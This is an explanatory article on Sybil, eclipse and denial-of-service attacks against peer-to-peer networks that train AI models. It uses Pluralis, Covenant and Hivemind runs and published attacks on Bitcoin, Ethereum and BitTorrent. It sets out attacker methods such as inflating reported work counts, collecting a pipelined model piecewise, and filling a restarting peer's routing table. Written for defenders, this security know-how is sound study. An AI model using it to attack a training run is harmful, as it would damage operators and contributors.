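# Sybil, eclipse and denial-of-service attacks on peer-to-peer model training networks

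## How an open training swarm finds peers and combines their work

An open training swarm is a group of computers that train one AI model together over the internet. The owners need not know one another. Anyone with suitable hardware can add a machine, and machines drop out without notice. The idea comes from volunteer computing projects such as Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' home computers. Training a neural network is harder to divide among machines because they have to combine their results repeatedly instead of each returning a finished piece of work.

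That constant combining exposes a swarm to attack by its own members. One party can pose as many participants (a Sybil attack), surround an honest machine so that everything it receives comes from the attacker (an eclipse attack), or keep the shared steps from finishing (denial of service). Each attack exploits something the swarm needs in order to work. What the swarm needs, and so what a defence has to protect, is easiest to see by following one newcomer from its first contact to its first contribution.

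A newcomer joins the network as a peer, which is an identity (in practice a cryptographic key) with an address. One person or machine can run several peers, and this causes many of the network's security problems.

### What the peers compute

A neural network is a long list of numbers, its parameters or weights. To train it, a machine runs examples through the network, measures the error (the loss) and computes the gradient, a vector with one entry per parameter that gives how fast the loss would change if that parameter went up. An optimizer then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For a batch of B examples, the gradient is the mean of the gradients of the single examples:

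g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

In data parallelism, every peer holds a copy of the model and works on different data. Because a batch's gradient is an average over its examples, ten peers can each process a tenth of the batch and average their results to get the gradient that one large machine would have computed. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) describes an early run that used this method to train a language model with 40 volunteers. Each peer accumulated gradients at its own pace until the group reached the target batch size. The peers then averaged their gradients and took one optimizer step.

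Pipeline parallelism lets a swarm train a model too large for a home graphics card. The operator cuts the network's layers into consecutive stages, and each peer holds only one. Intermediate results (activations) travel forward from stage to stage, and gradients travel back along the same route. Swarms can combine the two methods by having several peers hold copies of each stage and average only with others holding the same stage. Pluralis-8B, a 2026 run by the company Pluralis Research, worked this way. According to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), the model had seven stages, and lightweight processes called trainers, which ran without graphics cards, passed each piece of data through one peer per stage.

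Swarms average seldom and send little because home connections are slow. With 60 megabits per second of upload and plain data parallelism, a model of 671 billion parameters would take 5,000 years to train, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). In Pluralis-8B, each peer took optimizer steps on its own gradients, and every 20 steps the peers of a stage averaged a different 5% of their weights, so that all the weights were averaged once every 400 steps. For a middle stage of about 907 million parameters, this meant communicating 181 megabytes per peer per round, according to Pluralis' *Memory & Communication* guide. In the run described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each peer trained alone for 30 steps and then shared the difference between its starting and finishing weights, compressed more than 146-fold. Whether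 peers exchange gradients, weights or differences of weights, they average a long vector that many parties hold in slightly different versions.

### First contact and discovery

A new peer has to find the others before it can average anything with them. It starts with the addresses of a few bootstrap nodes, the machines from which the network grows. The documentation for Hivemind, an open-source library for training models over the internet, recommends using one or more machines that have public addresses and are always online. The new peer contacts one of them to get the addresses of more peers, and can then look up the rest itself.

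An open training swarm finds peers through a distributed hash table (DHT), a store of keys and values spread across the peers, with no central server. Hivemind, like the file-sharing network IPFS, uses a DHT design called Kademlia, which Petar Maymounkov and David Mazières published in 2002. Every node has an identifier, which is a string of bits. A hash function turns each key's name into an identifier of the same length. The distance between two identifiers is their XOR, the binary number with a 1 wherever their bits differ and a 0 wherever they agree.

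The original design uses 160-bit identifiers, but four bits are enough to show the method. The distance between 1100 and 1101 is 0001, or 1. The distance between 0111 and 1000 is 1111, or 15, the largest possible with four bits, even though they are the ordinary numbers 7 and 8. A difference in the first bit adds more to the distance than differences in all the later bits combined, so two identifiers are close when they start with the same bits.

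Suppose a swarm of seven nodes stores a record under the key 1101, and the newcomer's identifier is 0010.

| Node | XOR with 1101 | Distance to the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 0001 | 1 |
| 1110 | 0011 | 3 |
| 1000 | 0101 | 5 |
| 1011 | 0110 | 6 |
| 0111 | 1010 | 10 |
| 0001 | 1100 | 12 |
| 0010 (newcomer) | 1111 | 15 |

Kademlia keeps each record on the k nodes closest to its key. With k = 2, those are 1100 and 1110. The newcomer has to reach them without a full list of members, because no node in a large network has one. It keeps a routing table made of buckets, each holding at most k addresses. One bucket covers the nodes whose first bit differs from its own (1xxx, half of all possible identifiers). The next covers those that share the first bit and differ in the second (01xx, a quarter). The last two cover 000x and the single identifier 0011. A node thus has detailed information about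 nodes with identifiers close to its own and a few contacts in every distant region.

Suppose the newcomer's first bucket holds 1000 and 1011. It queries both because they are the closest nodes to the key that it has addresses for. Node 1000 has 1100 and 1110 in its own bucket for 11xx and returns both addresses. The newcomer queries those two, receives the record, and stops because neither has the address of a closer node. The lookup is iterative, meaning that the newcomer sends every query itself and chooses the next node from the replies. Each step usually finds a node that matches at least one more leading bit of the key, so the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the network's size, to roughly ten for a thousand nodes. To store a record, a node looks up the k nodes closest to the key in the same way, then sends each a request to keep the value.

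According to Hivemind's reference pages, nodes in its distributed hash table communicate through three calls. A ping obtains a node's identifier and refreshes the routing table. A store call sends a node one or more records, and a find call returns the value if the node has it, along with the nearest peers in its routing table. Every record has an expiry time. Nodes prefer the version that expires later and may delete expired records, so a crashed peer disappears from the hash table without anyone having to remove it.

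### Joining a run in progress

Kademlia only stores and finds records, and Hivemind adds the functions needed for training. According to Snewin in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, the library provides the DHT, communication routines that keep working when peers drop out, a mechanism for averaging, and a framework for placing a model's layers on different machines. The Pluralis engineers built their first public run, Node0-7.5B, on Hivemind. The library is still maintained, and PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages, lists a release from January of that year.

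In Pluralis-8B, a newcomer first needed a pass from the company's admission server, which also assigned it to a stage. It then downloaded a recent snapshot of the weights and the optimizer's internal state from cloud storage. According to Pluralis' *Contributor Join Flow* guide, this took from tens of seconds to a few minutes on a stable 200-megabit line. In the earlier Node0-7.5B, a newcomer copied the state from a peer already in its stage, at 2.4 gigabytes per layer, and only during the first tenth of a batch so that the transfer would not overlap with averaging. The older method needs less central infrastructure, but the newcomer's whole starting model comes from whichever peer it happens to find.

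After loading its state, the newcomer announces itself by writing a record to its stage's DHT. The record contains its identity and the stage it serves, and the newcomer renews it about every 30 seconds. Trainers read these records to decide where to send data, and peers of the same stage read them to find each other.

Each peer also writes its running count of processed samples to a shared key in the DHT, because no single peer can tell when the group has processed a full batch. In Pluralis-8B, every peer in a stage took its optimizer step once the stage's total passed 2,048 samples. An attacker who can alter or hide these short records can therefore affect when peers take optimizer steps without changing any gradients.

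The last use of the DHT is matchmaking, in which peers find each other and fix the group for the next averaging round. Every 20 steps, the peers of a stage declared themselves under a matchmaking key and waited up to 40 seconds for the rest. Accounts differ on how the group was then settled. In Pluralis' own guide, the candidate with the lowest identifier becomes the leader, and the group's composition is sent back to the members. In Avraham and colleagues' account, there is no leader, and every peer works out the same ordered list from its own view of the DHT. The difference matters to a defender because a leader is one more peer whose failure can spoil a round, while a leaderless group depends on all its members reading the same records.

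### The averaging round

Once the group is fixed, its members average their vectors with a butterfly all-reduce, which spreads the load because sending every vector to one machine would swamp that machine's connection. It cuts each vector into slices and makes a different peer, called the reducer, responsible for averaging each slice. For example, three peers, A, B and C, might each have a vector of three numbers.

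| | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer A holds | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Peer B holds | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Peer C holds | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Reducer | A | B | C |
| Average | 3 | 4 | 3 |

B sends its 6 and C sends its 0 to A, which averages them with its own 3, while B does the same for slice 2 and C for slice 3. Each reducer then sends its result to the other two, so all three peers finish with (3, 4, 3). Each peer has sent two slices to be averaged and two copies of its own averaged slice, or four thirds of a vector in total. With n peers, each sends 2(n − 1)/n vectors, which is always less than two, whereas a single server would have to receive n vectors and send n back.

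Real rounds add weights. In Pluralis-8B a reducer multiplied each peer's values by the number of samples that peer had processed since the last round and divided by the total:

average = (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

The run gave newcomers a weight of zero in the average, so they received the result without affecting it. A newcomer's downloaded snapshot is always somewhat out of date, and including its stale model weights would set back the group's training. The newcomer joined its first averaging round at weight zero and continued that way for 400 steps, typically several hours, with no data to process. It then processed real data for another 100 steps to warm up its optimizer, still at weight zero, before its contributions counted. Pluralis designed the delay for convergence, but it may also help defenders, because a new identity that follows the protocol cannot influence the model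 weights for the first few hours.

The run also differed from the standard design because only machines operated by Pluralis served as reducers. Contributors just sent their slices and got averages back.

### Open runs so far

Four recent training runs show how far practice has moved from a pure peer-to-peer design. Pluralis' overview, *What is Agora?*, lists a "Metadata Store for peer coordination" among the things being tested in the company's latest run, Pluralis-13B.

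| Run | Date | Model size (parameters) | Participants | How peers coordinate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 303 active | Hivemind's DHT, with rewritten matchmaking | Snewin |
| Covenant-72B | Report of March 2026 | 72 billion | At least 70 peers over the run, 16.9 per round on average | Bittensor blockchain, a validator and cloud storage | Lidin and colleagues |
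| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 8.6 billion | 330 contributor nodes, plus the operator's | DHT and hivemind's matchmaking, behind an admission server | Avraham and colleagues |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | – | Central Metadata Store | Pluralis |

The participant counts are somewhat doubtful, and none of them measures the number of independent people, which would be the most useful figure for a defender. Snewin gives 303 active participants for Node0-7.5B and also "over 1.7k" graphics cards, but doesn't reconcile the two figures. Each Covenant-72B peer used at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre cards, and the count of 70 is a lower bound on the number of parties involved because an identity on the Bittensor blockchain can change owner.

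Only Node0-7.5B and Pluralis-8B used the system described above. Pluralis' *Training Architecture* guide describes the current design, in which the company's own central service now handles discovery, progress tracking and matchmaking, and peers connect directly only to exchange bulk data. Covenant-72B's peers shared updates through cloud storage instead of direct connections. A validator scored the updates and chose at most 20 per round, which every peer then downloaded. Psyche, the network described in Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, coordinates through another blockchain, Solana. Its 40-billion-parameter Consilience run accepted only approved participants, as did INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's 10-billion-parameter run, so neither was open in the sense used here.

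Even the entries in the table differ in how open they are. In a May 2026 snapshot of the Pluralis-8B dashboard, Pluralis supplied 92% of the swarm's computing power and contributors supplied 8%. Contributors could join only the middle stages. Avraham and colleagues themselves say that the run "was not decentralized". It ran for 40 days, which is good evidence that the system can handle unreliable strangers but rather weak evidence that it can handle hostile ones.

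Training runs over the internet remain much smaller than those for leading commercial models. In December 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, put the largest internet runs at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, about a thousandth of its estimate for the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, which was still training then, also falls within that range. Its 1.1 trillion tokens come to about 5 × 10²³ operations by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token of text. Epoch also found that internet training had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models, though it doubted that such projects could match frontier hardware this decade. None of the 2026 runs in the table exceeds the December range, so the gap has more likely widened than narrowed.

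### Where an attacker can press

The newcomer's path passes through identities, discovery and rounds, and each of them gives an attacker a different kind of hold.

Creating an identity takes almost no effort. The Agora client generates a key file the first time it starts, and a user who loses the file returns with a new identity, according to Pluralis' *Advanced* guide. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many peers to gain influence that the network grants per identity. In an open training swarm, each identity can gain entries in routing buckets, a position close to a key, and a place in an averaging group. Covenant-72B grants less influence per identity, because an extra identity affects the model only if the validator selects its updates.

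Discovery determines what a peer can see. In an eclipse attack, an attacker controls that view by controlling all of the peer's connections or all the nodes that store a record. In the four-bit example, an attacker who runs nodes 1100 and 1110 can withhold the record under key 1101 or serve an old copy, and the honest nodes elsewhere in the table will not notice. Taking over a peer's connections is mainly a threat to newcomers, because their view of the swarm begins with whatever the bootstrap nodes return. Attackers often use Sybil identities to carry out an eclipse, but the two are separate problems, because an eclipse depends on where the attacker's nodes are as well as how many there are. A few well-placed nodes may be able to isolate a victim even if a thousand fakes scattered at random might not isolate anyone.

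A denial-of-service attack makes a peer, a service or a shared step unavailable or too slow to be useful. Rounds need several peers to finish together, so if B vanishes after the others have sent it their slices, nobody receives an average for slice 2. A and C keep their own differing values there, though timeouts let them carry on. Flooding a bootstrap node or an admission server with requests keeps new peers from joining. Pluralis' *Fault Tolerance* guide says that losing a pipeline peer is fatal only when it leaves a whole stage empty, so the stage with the fewest peers is the most vulnerable.

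Churn, the ordinary joining, leaving and failing of peers, makes denial of service hard to diagnose. Pluralis-8B had 669 joins and 607 departures in its 40 days. A peer that drops out in the middle of a round may belong to an attacker or to someone whose home router restarted, and the two look alike to the peers connected to it.

A Byzantine peer may deviate from the protocol in any way, by fault or by intent. For example, it may finish every round on time but submit false numbers. In May 2026, Pluralis' *Overview* still listed defences against peers who join to disrupt training as future work, "not yet implemented". The company did have admission control, the rules and checks that decide which identities may take part. One rule limited each account to five active peers.

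## Estimating what fake identities would give an attacker

If a network allows five peers per account, one person with fifty accounts can still run 250 peers. Whether the limit is enough depends on who might attack the run, how many identities they could get, and how much each identity would help them. A threat model is a written answer to these questions. It also lists the attackers that the run is not designed to withstand, so that everyone judges a defence against the same attackers.

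### Who might attack, and what for

Four kinds of attacker cover most cases. The entries below are judgements, since nobody has surveyed the people who attack training swarms.

| Attacker | Resources to assume | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|
| Vandal | A few machines, many free accounts, some spare days | Delay, by stalling rounds or blocking admission |
| Rival project or company | Money to rent graphics cards and network addresses for weeks | Delay, or a majority that quietly makes the model worse |
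| Reward seeker | Machines that could also do honest work | Credit for work not done |
| State | Large numbers of machines and addresses, and power over network providers | Isolation of chosen peers, or a lasting majority |

The reward seeker is the easiest to overlook, because they want the run to continue. Snewin gives the example of a worker that submits random gradients because they take less computation than correct ones. Networks that pay participants give them a clear motive to do this. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) reports that Bittensor has 128 active subnets, each with up to 256 participants, and distributes newly minted currency in proportion to scores. The miners, who do the work, get 41% of a subnet's share, the validators who score them get another 41%, and the subnet's owner gets 18%. Anyone running a swarm on such terms should expect participants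 to look for ways to score well with the least work, including getting paid twice for the same work under two names.

An attacker may also want to steal the model, which takes few identities. In pipeline parallelism each peer holds one stage, so an attacker with a peer in every stage could collect the whole model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) calls this a piecewise Sybil attack and proposes scrambling the values at each stage boundary to prevent it. Seven peers, about 2% of Pluralis-8B's 330 contributor nodes, would have covered its seven stages if contributors had been able to join the first and last stages. An operator who watches only for attackers with a large share of the nodes would miss this attack.

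The model also has to cover what an attacker can do after getting in. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) describes four groups of attacks. A hostile peer can send false gradients, return a false average when it serves as a reducer, falsely accuse honest peers, or break the protocol in another way, such as refusing to send data in time. Not every design allows all four. Contributors to Pluralis-8B, for example, never served as reducers, so they could not return false averages.

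It is safer to assume a competent attacker. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) concerns a related kind of training, but its threat model is a good one to copy. Its attacker can create any number of keys, obtain the current model, coordinate all its identities, and vary their updates slightly so that each resembles an honest one in scale. A defence that only catches identical copies would fail against this attacker, and that should be clear on paper before anyone relies on the defence. The threat model also lists its assumptions and the threats it leaves out.

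A usable threat model ends with a testable requirement, such as "An attacker with 50 graphics cards, 500 network addresses and no access to our servers, active for two weeks, must not be able to hold half the places in any averaging group or stop averaging for more than an hour." These figures are illustrative. Most operators can price the cards and addresses, but it is much harder to work out how many identities they would support.

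### Why a swarm cannot count its members

John Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which gave the attack its name, proved that participants who know nothing about each other cannot reliably tell how many of them there are. Its proofs still determine which defences are worth building.

Douceur calls the person or machine behind an identity an entity. An honest entity presents one identity, while a dishonest one may present several. Douceur models a network with fewer problems than the internet, in which every message arrives and no participant can flood another. If identities can't be counted under those conditions, they can't be counted in a real swarm.

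To check whether two identities belong to different entities, a participant can ask a trusted agency, test the identities itself, or rely on other participants to vouch for them. Without a trusted agency, only testing and vouching remain.

**Testing.** Two identities can prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one entity could not do alone. Douceur gives three such tests:

- Communication: the tester asks everyone to reply and accepts only the replies that arrive within a short time.
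- Storage: the tester sends each identity a large amount of unique data that cannot be compressed, then asks for excerpts from it.
- Computation: the tester gives each identity a different puzzle with a time limit.

A resource test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as at least ρ identities. Pluralis-8B required each peer to have 200 megabits per second of download bandwidth and 80 gigabytes of memory, and Avraham and colleagues report contributors with as much as 7.7 gigabits per second and 2 terabytes. The best-connected node therefore had enough bandwidth for 38 minimal peers, and the node with the most memory had enough for 25. Each peer also needed a suitable graphics card, so the scarcest resource would have limited an attacker to fewer identities than these figures suggest.

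Even that limit holds only if the tester examines all identities at once. Otherwise the attacker can pass under one name, free its machine, and pass again under another, any number of times. Open swarms admit newcomers at any time, so a one-off entrance test has this weakness. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for new excerpts and expel any identity that fails. But the test data then takes up most of the participant's storage, unless it is data that somebody wanted to keep anyway. Training might serve a similar purpose, since a peer that must keep processing batches cannot use its graphics card for another identity.

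**Vouching.** Suppose a participant accepts any newcomer that q accepted identities vouch for. Attackers who hold q accepted identities can then vouch for an unlimited number of new ones. The attackers can be a group of q dishonest entities, or a smaller group with enough resources to pass the tests q times.

A single attacker with the minimum resources can also gain extra identities if honest participants run their tests at different times. The attacker passes the tests of one group of q participants under one name, then those of another group under a different name, and each group vouches for the name it tested. With C honest participants, this gives the attacker C/q identities, rounded down. In a swarm of 330 honest peers where 16 peers must vouch for each identity, the attacker gets 20 identities. If the swarm can survive half of its identities being hostile, it can then survive only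 one fortieth (2.5%) of its participants being hostile.

Without an authority, a system can keep out fake identities only if all participants have nearly the same resources, they all test every identity at the same time, and the number of vouchers required is greater than the number of dishonest participants. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for any large system. An open training swarm violates the first two by design, because it accepts machines with very different resources and lets them join at any time.

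This rules out a purely technical way to limit a swarm of strangers to one peer per person. An authority could still enforce that limit, and many systems rely on one implicitly. Douceur mentions a storage system that derived each node's identifier partly from its internet address. Its security depended on the organisations that allocate addresses, and a proposed privacy feature in IPv6, the newer addressing standard, would have removed much of that protection. Similarly, the protection from a limit of five peers per account depends on how strictly accounts are issued.

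The proofs also leave open two ways to reduce the damage without counting participants. An operator can make identities expensive enough to limit how many an attacker can afford on a given budget, or arrange the swarm so that an extra identity gains the attacker little.

### Influence per identity and influence per unit of work

To see how much an extra identity gains, the operator has to go through the swarm's mechanisms and ask what each one rewards.

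| What an attacker can gain | Grows with | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for admitting or removing a peer | Identities | Any system of vouching |
| Places in an averaging group or in a run with a size limit | Identities | Pluralis-8B |
| Positions close to a key in the hash table | Identities, and where they sit | Node0-7.5B, Pluralis-8B |
| Validator seats drawn at random from the peers | Identities | Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol |
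| Weight in an average | Samples processed, as reported by the peer | Pluralis-8B |
| Batches of data to process | Measured speed | Pluralis-8B |

If a network weights each participant's values by the number of samples it processed, fake identities give an attacker no extra influence over the average, as long as the sample counts are true. A machine that processes 100 samples under one name gets a weight of 100. If it splits the work evenly among ten names, each gets a weight of 10 and the total is unchanged.

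In Pluralis-8B, peers reported their own work counts, which determined their weight. A modified client that reported ten times its real count would have gained as much extra weight as nine more machines, without needing another identity. The run's admission server did check for modified clients. Comparing each peer's count with the trainers' records would be a stronger check, because the trainers send out the batches and measure how fast they come back.

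A system can give new identities an advantage by accident. In the original design behind Node0-7.5B, trainers put newly joined workers at the front of the queue for data to learn their speed quickly. Snewin reports that slow machines frequently joining and leaving cut the throughput of the whole system. The engineers fixed the problem by moving newcomers to the back of the queue. No attacker was involved, but anyone able to create identities freely could have caused the same slowdown on purpose.

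A system can be strong in one layer and weak in the layer beneath. Parkhomenko, Myrutenko and colleagues point out in *Improving resistance to Sybil attacks in decentralized networks using the RTCT protocol* (2026) that controlling Bitcoin's ledger requires more than half of the network's computing power, but an attacker can surround a single Bitcoin node with fake peers without any such power. A training swarm has the same gap if it weights averages by work but lets anyone join its hash table. Pluralis-13B closes this gap with a central store, where, according to Pluralis, peers must sign the records they write. An attacker there gains nothing by placing fake identities close to a key, but could still use them to fill places in averaging groups.

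### How many fakes make a majority

For the mechanisms that reward identities, an operator can calculate the danger. Take a swarm of 330 peers, the number of contributor nodes in Pluralis-8B. The answer depends on whether fakes replace honest peers or join them. If the swarm has 330 places and no more, an attacker who wants a share f needs 330f of them. If 330 honest peers are already there and the swarm can grow, the attacker needs s fakes such that s/(330 + s) = f, which gives

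s = 330f / (1 − f)

Now suppose the swarm draws a random group of 16 peers to average together or to vote. A hostile majority means at least nine of the 16. For a swarm of N peers with s fakes, the exact chance is

P = Σ C(s, k) · C(N − s, 16 − k) / C(N, 16), summed over k from 9 to 16

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The last two columns of the table use N = 330.

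| Hostile share | Fakes needed, 330 places in all | Fakes needed, added to 330 honest peers | Chance that 9 or more of 16 are hostile | Chance that 8 or more of 16 are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66 | 83 | 0.11% | 0.57% |
| 40% | 132 | 220 | 13.6% | 28.0% |
| 50% | 165 | 330 | 39.9% | 60.1% |

If the fakes join alongside honest peers instead of replacing them, the chances of a majority are slightly higher, at 0.12%, 13.9% and 40.1% for shares of 20%, 40% and 50%. The chance at a 50% share is below one half because a fifth of groups split evenly between fake and honest peers. If the fakes replace honest peers, an attacker that doubles its share from 20% to 40% needs twice as many fakes and becomes 125 times as likely to control a given group.

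Even a small chance of an attacker gaining a majority in any one group adds up over a long run. A swarm of 330 peers can form 20 groups of 16 each round. If 20% of the peers are hostile, the attacker could expect a majority in one of those groups about every 46 rounds. An operator should therefore set the acceptable risk for the whole run and calculate the acceptable risk per group from that.

A hostile majority matters only where the swarm uses a rule that a minority cannot break. Gorbunov and colleagues note that one hostile peer can move a plain average as far as it likes by sending large enough numbers. Their protocol uses a more robust average and assumes that fewer than half of the peers are hostile. They tested it with seven hostile peers out of 16. The last column of the table is the relevant one for this kind of defence, because a group with eight hostile members already breaks the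 assumption.

The real Pluralis-8B run was both easier and harder to take over than these figures suggest. It was easier because the 330 nodes came and went over 40 days and the run admitted only 60 contributors at a time, so an attacker needed only 30 peers to hold half the contributor places. About 600 departures in five weeks of public access freed about 17 places a day. An attacker who won a third of those places and never left would have held 30 in under a week.

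A hostile majority was harder to get because the groups were not random draws from all the peers. Each stage averaged as one group, and a middle stage had about 12 contributors and four machines run by Pluralis, so nine of the 12 contributors would have had to be hostile. If half of the 60 contributors had been hostile and the admission server had spread them at random, the chance of this in a given stage would have been 5.2%, compared with roughly 40% in the table. The four trusted machines make a large difference where the number of peers matters, but they help less with each peer's weight in the average, which was based on the samples that peer reported.

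### Sybil attacks in other networks

The best evidence that people create identities on this scale comes from file sharing. BitTorrent's Mainline DHT is a Kademlia network that lets users find others who have the same file. In *Real-World Sybil Attacks in BitTorrent Mainline DHT* (2012), Wang and Kangasharju estimated that the network contained about 300,000 Sybil identities and that the number was rising.

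They had been sampling the network every 30 minutes since December 2010. To find fakes, they searched for random identifiers that almost certainly did not exist. No honest node would claim one, so they could identify any machine that did as a fake. They also set up honeypots, which are decoy nodes and files that no ordinary user had reason to contact, and recorded who contacted them.

One party, which the researchers called Mr. 50 after the first digits of its address, accounted for 56% of the Sybils. It maintained between 80,000 and 290,000 of them during 2011 from a few rented machines in Amazon's cloud. It could run this many because the machines kept no record of the identities they had claimed and gave random answers to some messages, which the network's software did not check. A second party, using addresses belonging to a large international internet provider, accounted for 27%. It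 inserted itself next to the records of particular files and seems to have been steering the provider's customers towards copies held inside its own network, presumably to save on traffic.

Wang and Kangasharju saw no overt malice from either party, and Mr. 50 appeared to be monitoring what people published. A threat model limited to attackers who want to destroy the run would have left both of them out. Either could still have done serious damage, because both were in a position to intercept or hide a large part of the network's records.

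These numbers do not apply directly to a training swarm. Mainline let nodes choose their own identifiers, and clients did not check that a reply came from the identifier they had contacted. Wang and Kangasharju proposed adding that check, which would force an attacker to keep track of every identity it had claimed. Each identity also costs far more in a swarm that admits only machines with a graphics card. But if a swarm's hash table accepts anyone who connects, the number of machines an attacker owns is a poor guide to the number of nodes it can run there.

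*Friend or Foe?* (2025) describes a Sybil cluster in the live network of Monero, a privacy-focused cryptocurrency, spread over seven densely populated blocks of addresses. Its nodes got other peers to pass on the cluster's addresses, and so became neighbours of many honest nodes. The cluster's scale, coordination and position in the network point to an adversary. It threatened the mechanism that hides where a payment originates.

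### The record for training swarms

There is no documented Sybil, eclipse or flooding attack on a training swarm, including swarms built on Hivemind, in run reports or research papers. News stories, forums and Hivemind's issue tracker may include incidents that never reached a paper. The attacks in the research literature are experiments. For example, *SENTINEL* (2026) presents attacks meant to interrupt pipeline-parallel training and a method for detecting them. The method catches strong attacks more often than weak ones.

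The clean record is weak evidence of safety because there have been few open runs, and most offered an attacker little to gain. *Hail to the Thief* (November 2025), a study of attacks on decentralised reinforcement learning, reported no known active system of that kind that paid its participants. Bittensor does pay for other kinds of AI work, so the incentives are already changing.

An attack could also have happened without anyone recognising it. Pluralis-8B received 3,334,054 requests to join from only 612 internet addresses, and refused 99.98% of them. Avraham and colleagues attribute this volume to demand, though in another setting an engineer might take it for a flooding attack. The details support their explanation, since 89% of the refusals came because the run was full, and a single client often sent thousands of requests before it got in. Outdated or modified clients, unreachable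 machines and invalid passes together made up less than 0.5% of refusals. That category could hide a few deliberate attempts, but it also includes people who had forgotten to update their software.

Around step 40,000 of the same run, a large group of contributors left at once. The loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. The cause is unknown. One owner may have withdrawn many machines, a cloud provider may have failed, or a network fault may have cut them off. If one owner was responsible, it had controlled a large block of the swarm's identities, whatever its intentions. To identify the cause, an operator needs to record peers' accounts, addresses and providers before they leave, then check which of these the departing peers shared.

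## Preventing a peer from being cut off from the swarm

An attacker needed 165 identities to control half of the 330-peer swarm in the earlier example, but needs far fewer to control what one peer sees. If that peer can find no honest partners, the attacker can fill the rest of its 16-member averaging group with 15 identities, which is under 5% of the swarm. A defence that relies on an honest majority then fails for that peer, even though most of the swarm is honest.

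### How hostile addresses fill a peer's table

A peer gets its information about the network from a table of addresses and its open connections. It selects its own outgoing connections, but anyone can start an incoming one, so an attacker can open as many of those as the peer will accept.

A peer fills its address table by recording the nodes that contact it and asking its neighbours for more addresses. A hostile neighbour can reply with only the addresses of other hostile nodes, and those nodes can do the same when the peer queries them.

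Kademlia's original design makes it hard to isolate a long-running peer whose routing table is full of live, honest nodes, because a new node gets into a full bucket only if an old entry has stopped responding. The attacker has to wait for those honest nodes to leave, find a flaw in how the software replaces them, or attack the peer just after a restart.

A restart closes all of a peer's connections and, in many designs, also empties its table of known peers. The peer then rebuilds its view of the network within seconds from whichever peers answer first. A newcomer is worse off because it has no earlier contacts to return to. Pluralis-8B had about 17 joins a day, and each time the joining peer had to build its view this way.

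An isolated peer may detect nothing wrong, because its neighbours still answer pings, its lookups finish and its rounds complete. As sprovoost.nl's *Attacking Bitcoin* (2022) points out, an isolated Bitcoin node still rejects invalid transactions and blocks. It can check them against fixed rules, but a training peer has no such rules for deciding whether a set of averaged weights is correct.

### Attacks on Bitcoin, Ethereum and IPFS nodes

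The measurements of eclipse attacks come from cryptocurrency and file-sharing networks. They show which weaknesses mattered and how long the fixes worked, but their success rates don't apply to training swarms.

**Bitcoin.** *Eclipse Attacks on Bitcoin's Peer-to-Peer Network* (Heilman, Kendler and colleagues, 2015) gave the first demonstration of an eclipse attack on a blockchain network. A Bitcoin node made eight outgoing connections and accepted more than a hundred incoming ones. It kept one table of addresses it had connected to and another of addresses it had only heard about. The attacker filled both tables, then waited for the node to restart and choose its eight outgoing connections from them.

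Heilman and colleagues calculated that a botnet of 4,600 machines would succeed at least 85% of the time, however large the network was. In tests on their own live nodes, 400 were enough. By comparison, if an attacker had simply added 8,192 well-behaved nodes to the roughly 7,200 public ones, the chance of getting all eight connections would have been

(8,192 / 15,392)⁸ ≈ 0.6%

Most of the attacker's advantage therefore came from how the software stored and replaced addresses. New hostile addresses could displace those of honest nodes that were still running. Bitcoin's developers enlarged the address tables and changed the replacement rules. *Total Eclipse of the Heart* (Prünster, Marsalek and Zefferer, 2020) reports that, of the fixes the developers adopted, keeping live peers instead of replacing them helped most.

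*A Stealthier Partitioning Attack against Bitcoin Peer-to-Peer Network* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2020) describes Erebus, a later attack in which the attacker runs a large internet network and does not need a botnet. The attacker fills the victim's table with addresses whose traffic passes through its own equipment, and gradually becomes the intermediary for every connection. Whitelists and rate limits do not work against this attack. Tran and colleagues suggest changes to Bitcoin that make it much harder, but would also alter how nodes choose peers and how fast data spreads.

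An Ethereum node was much easier to isolate. *Low-Resource Eclipse Attacks on Ethereum's Peer-to-Peer Network* (Marcus, Heilman and Goldberg, 2018) shows that an attacker needed two machines with one internet address each. Ethereum identified nodes by cryptographic keys alone, so one machine could pose as thousands of nodes.

The simpler attack took all 25 of a node's connection slots just after the node restarted, before it had made any outgoing connections. It worked in 49 of 50 trials on a node in New York and 43 of 53 on one in Singapore. In the other attack, the attacker chose identities that would land in the victim's buckets, so that the victim would select them for its outgoing connections. This succeeded in 34 of 51 restarts of a node that had been online for 33 days, and 44 of 50 restarts of one that had been online for an hour. Most failures happened because an honest node connected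 to the victim first.

The developers of geth, the main Ethereum client, released several fixes in February 2018:

- Incoming connections could take only 8 of the 25 slots.
- Nodes from one block of 256 neighbouring addresses (a /24) could take at most two places in a bucket and ten in the whole table.
- A restarting node refilled its table from saved peers and lookups before it accepted strangers.

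The proposal to keep the assignment of identities to buckets secret was not adopted because it would have broken Kademlia's lookups. It would also break lookups in a training swarm that finds its records through Kademlia.

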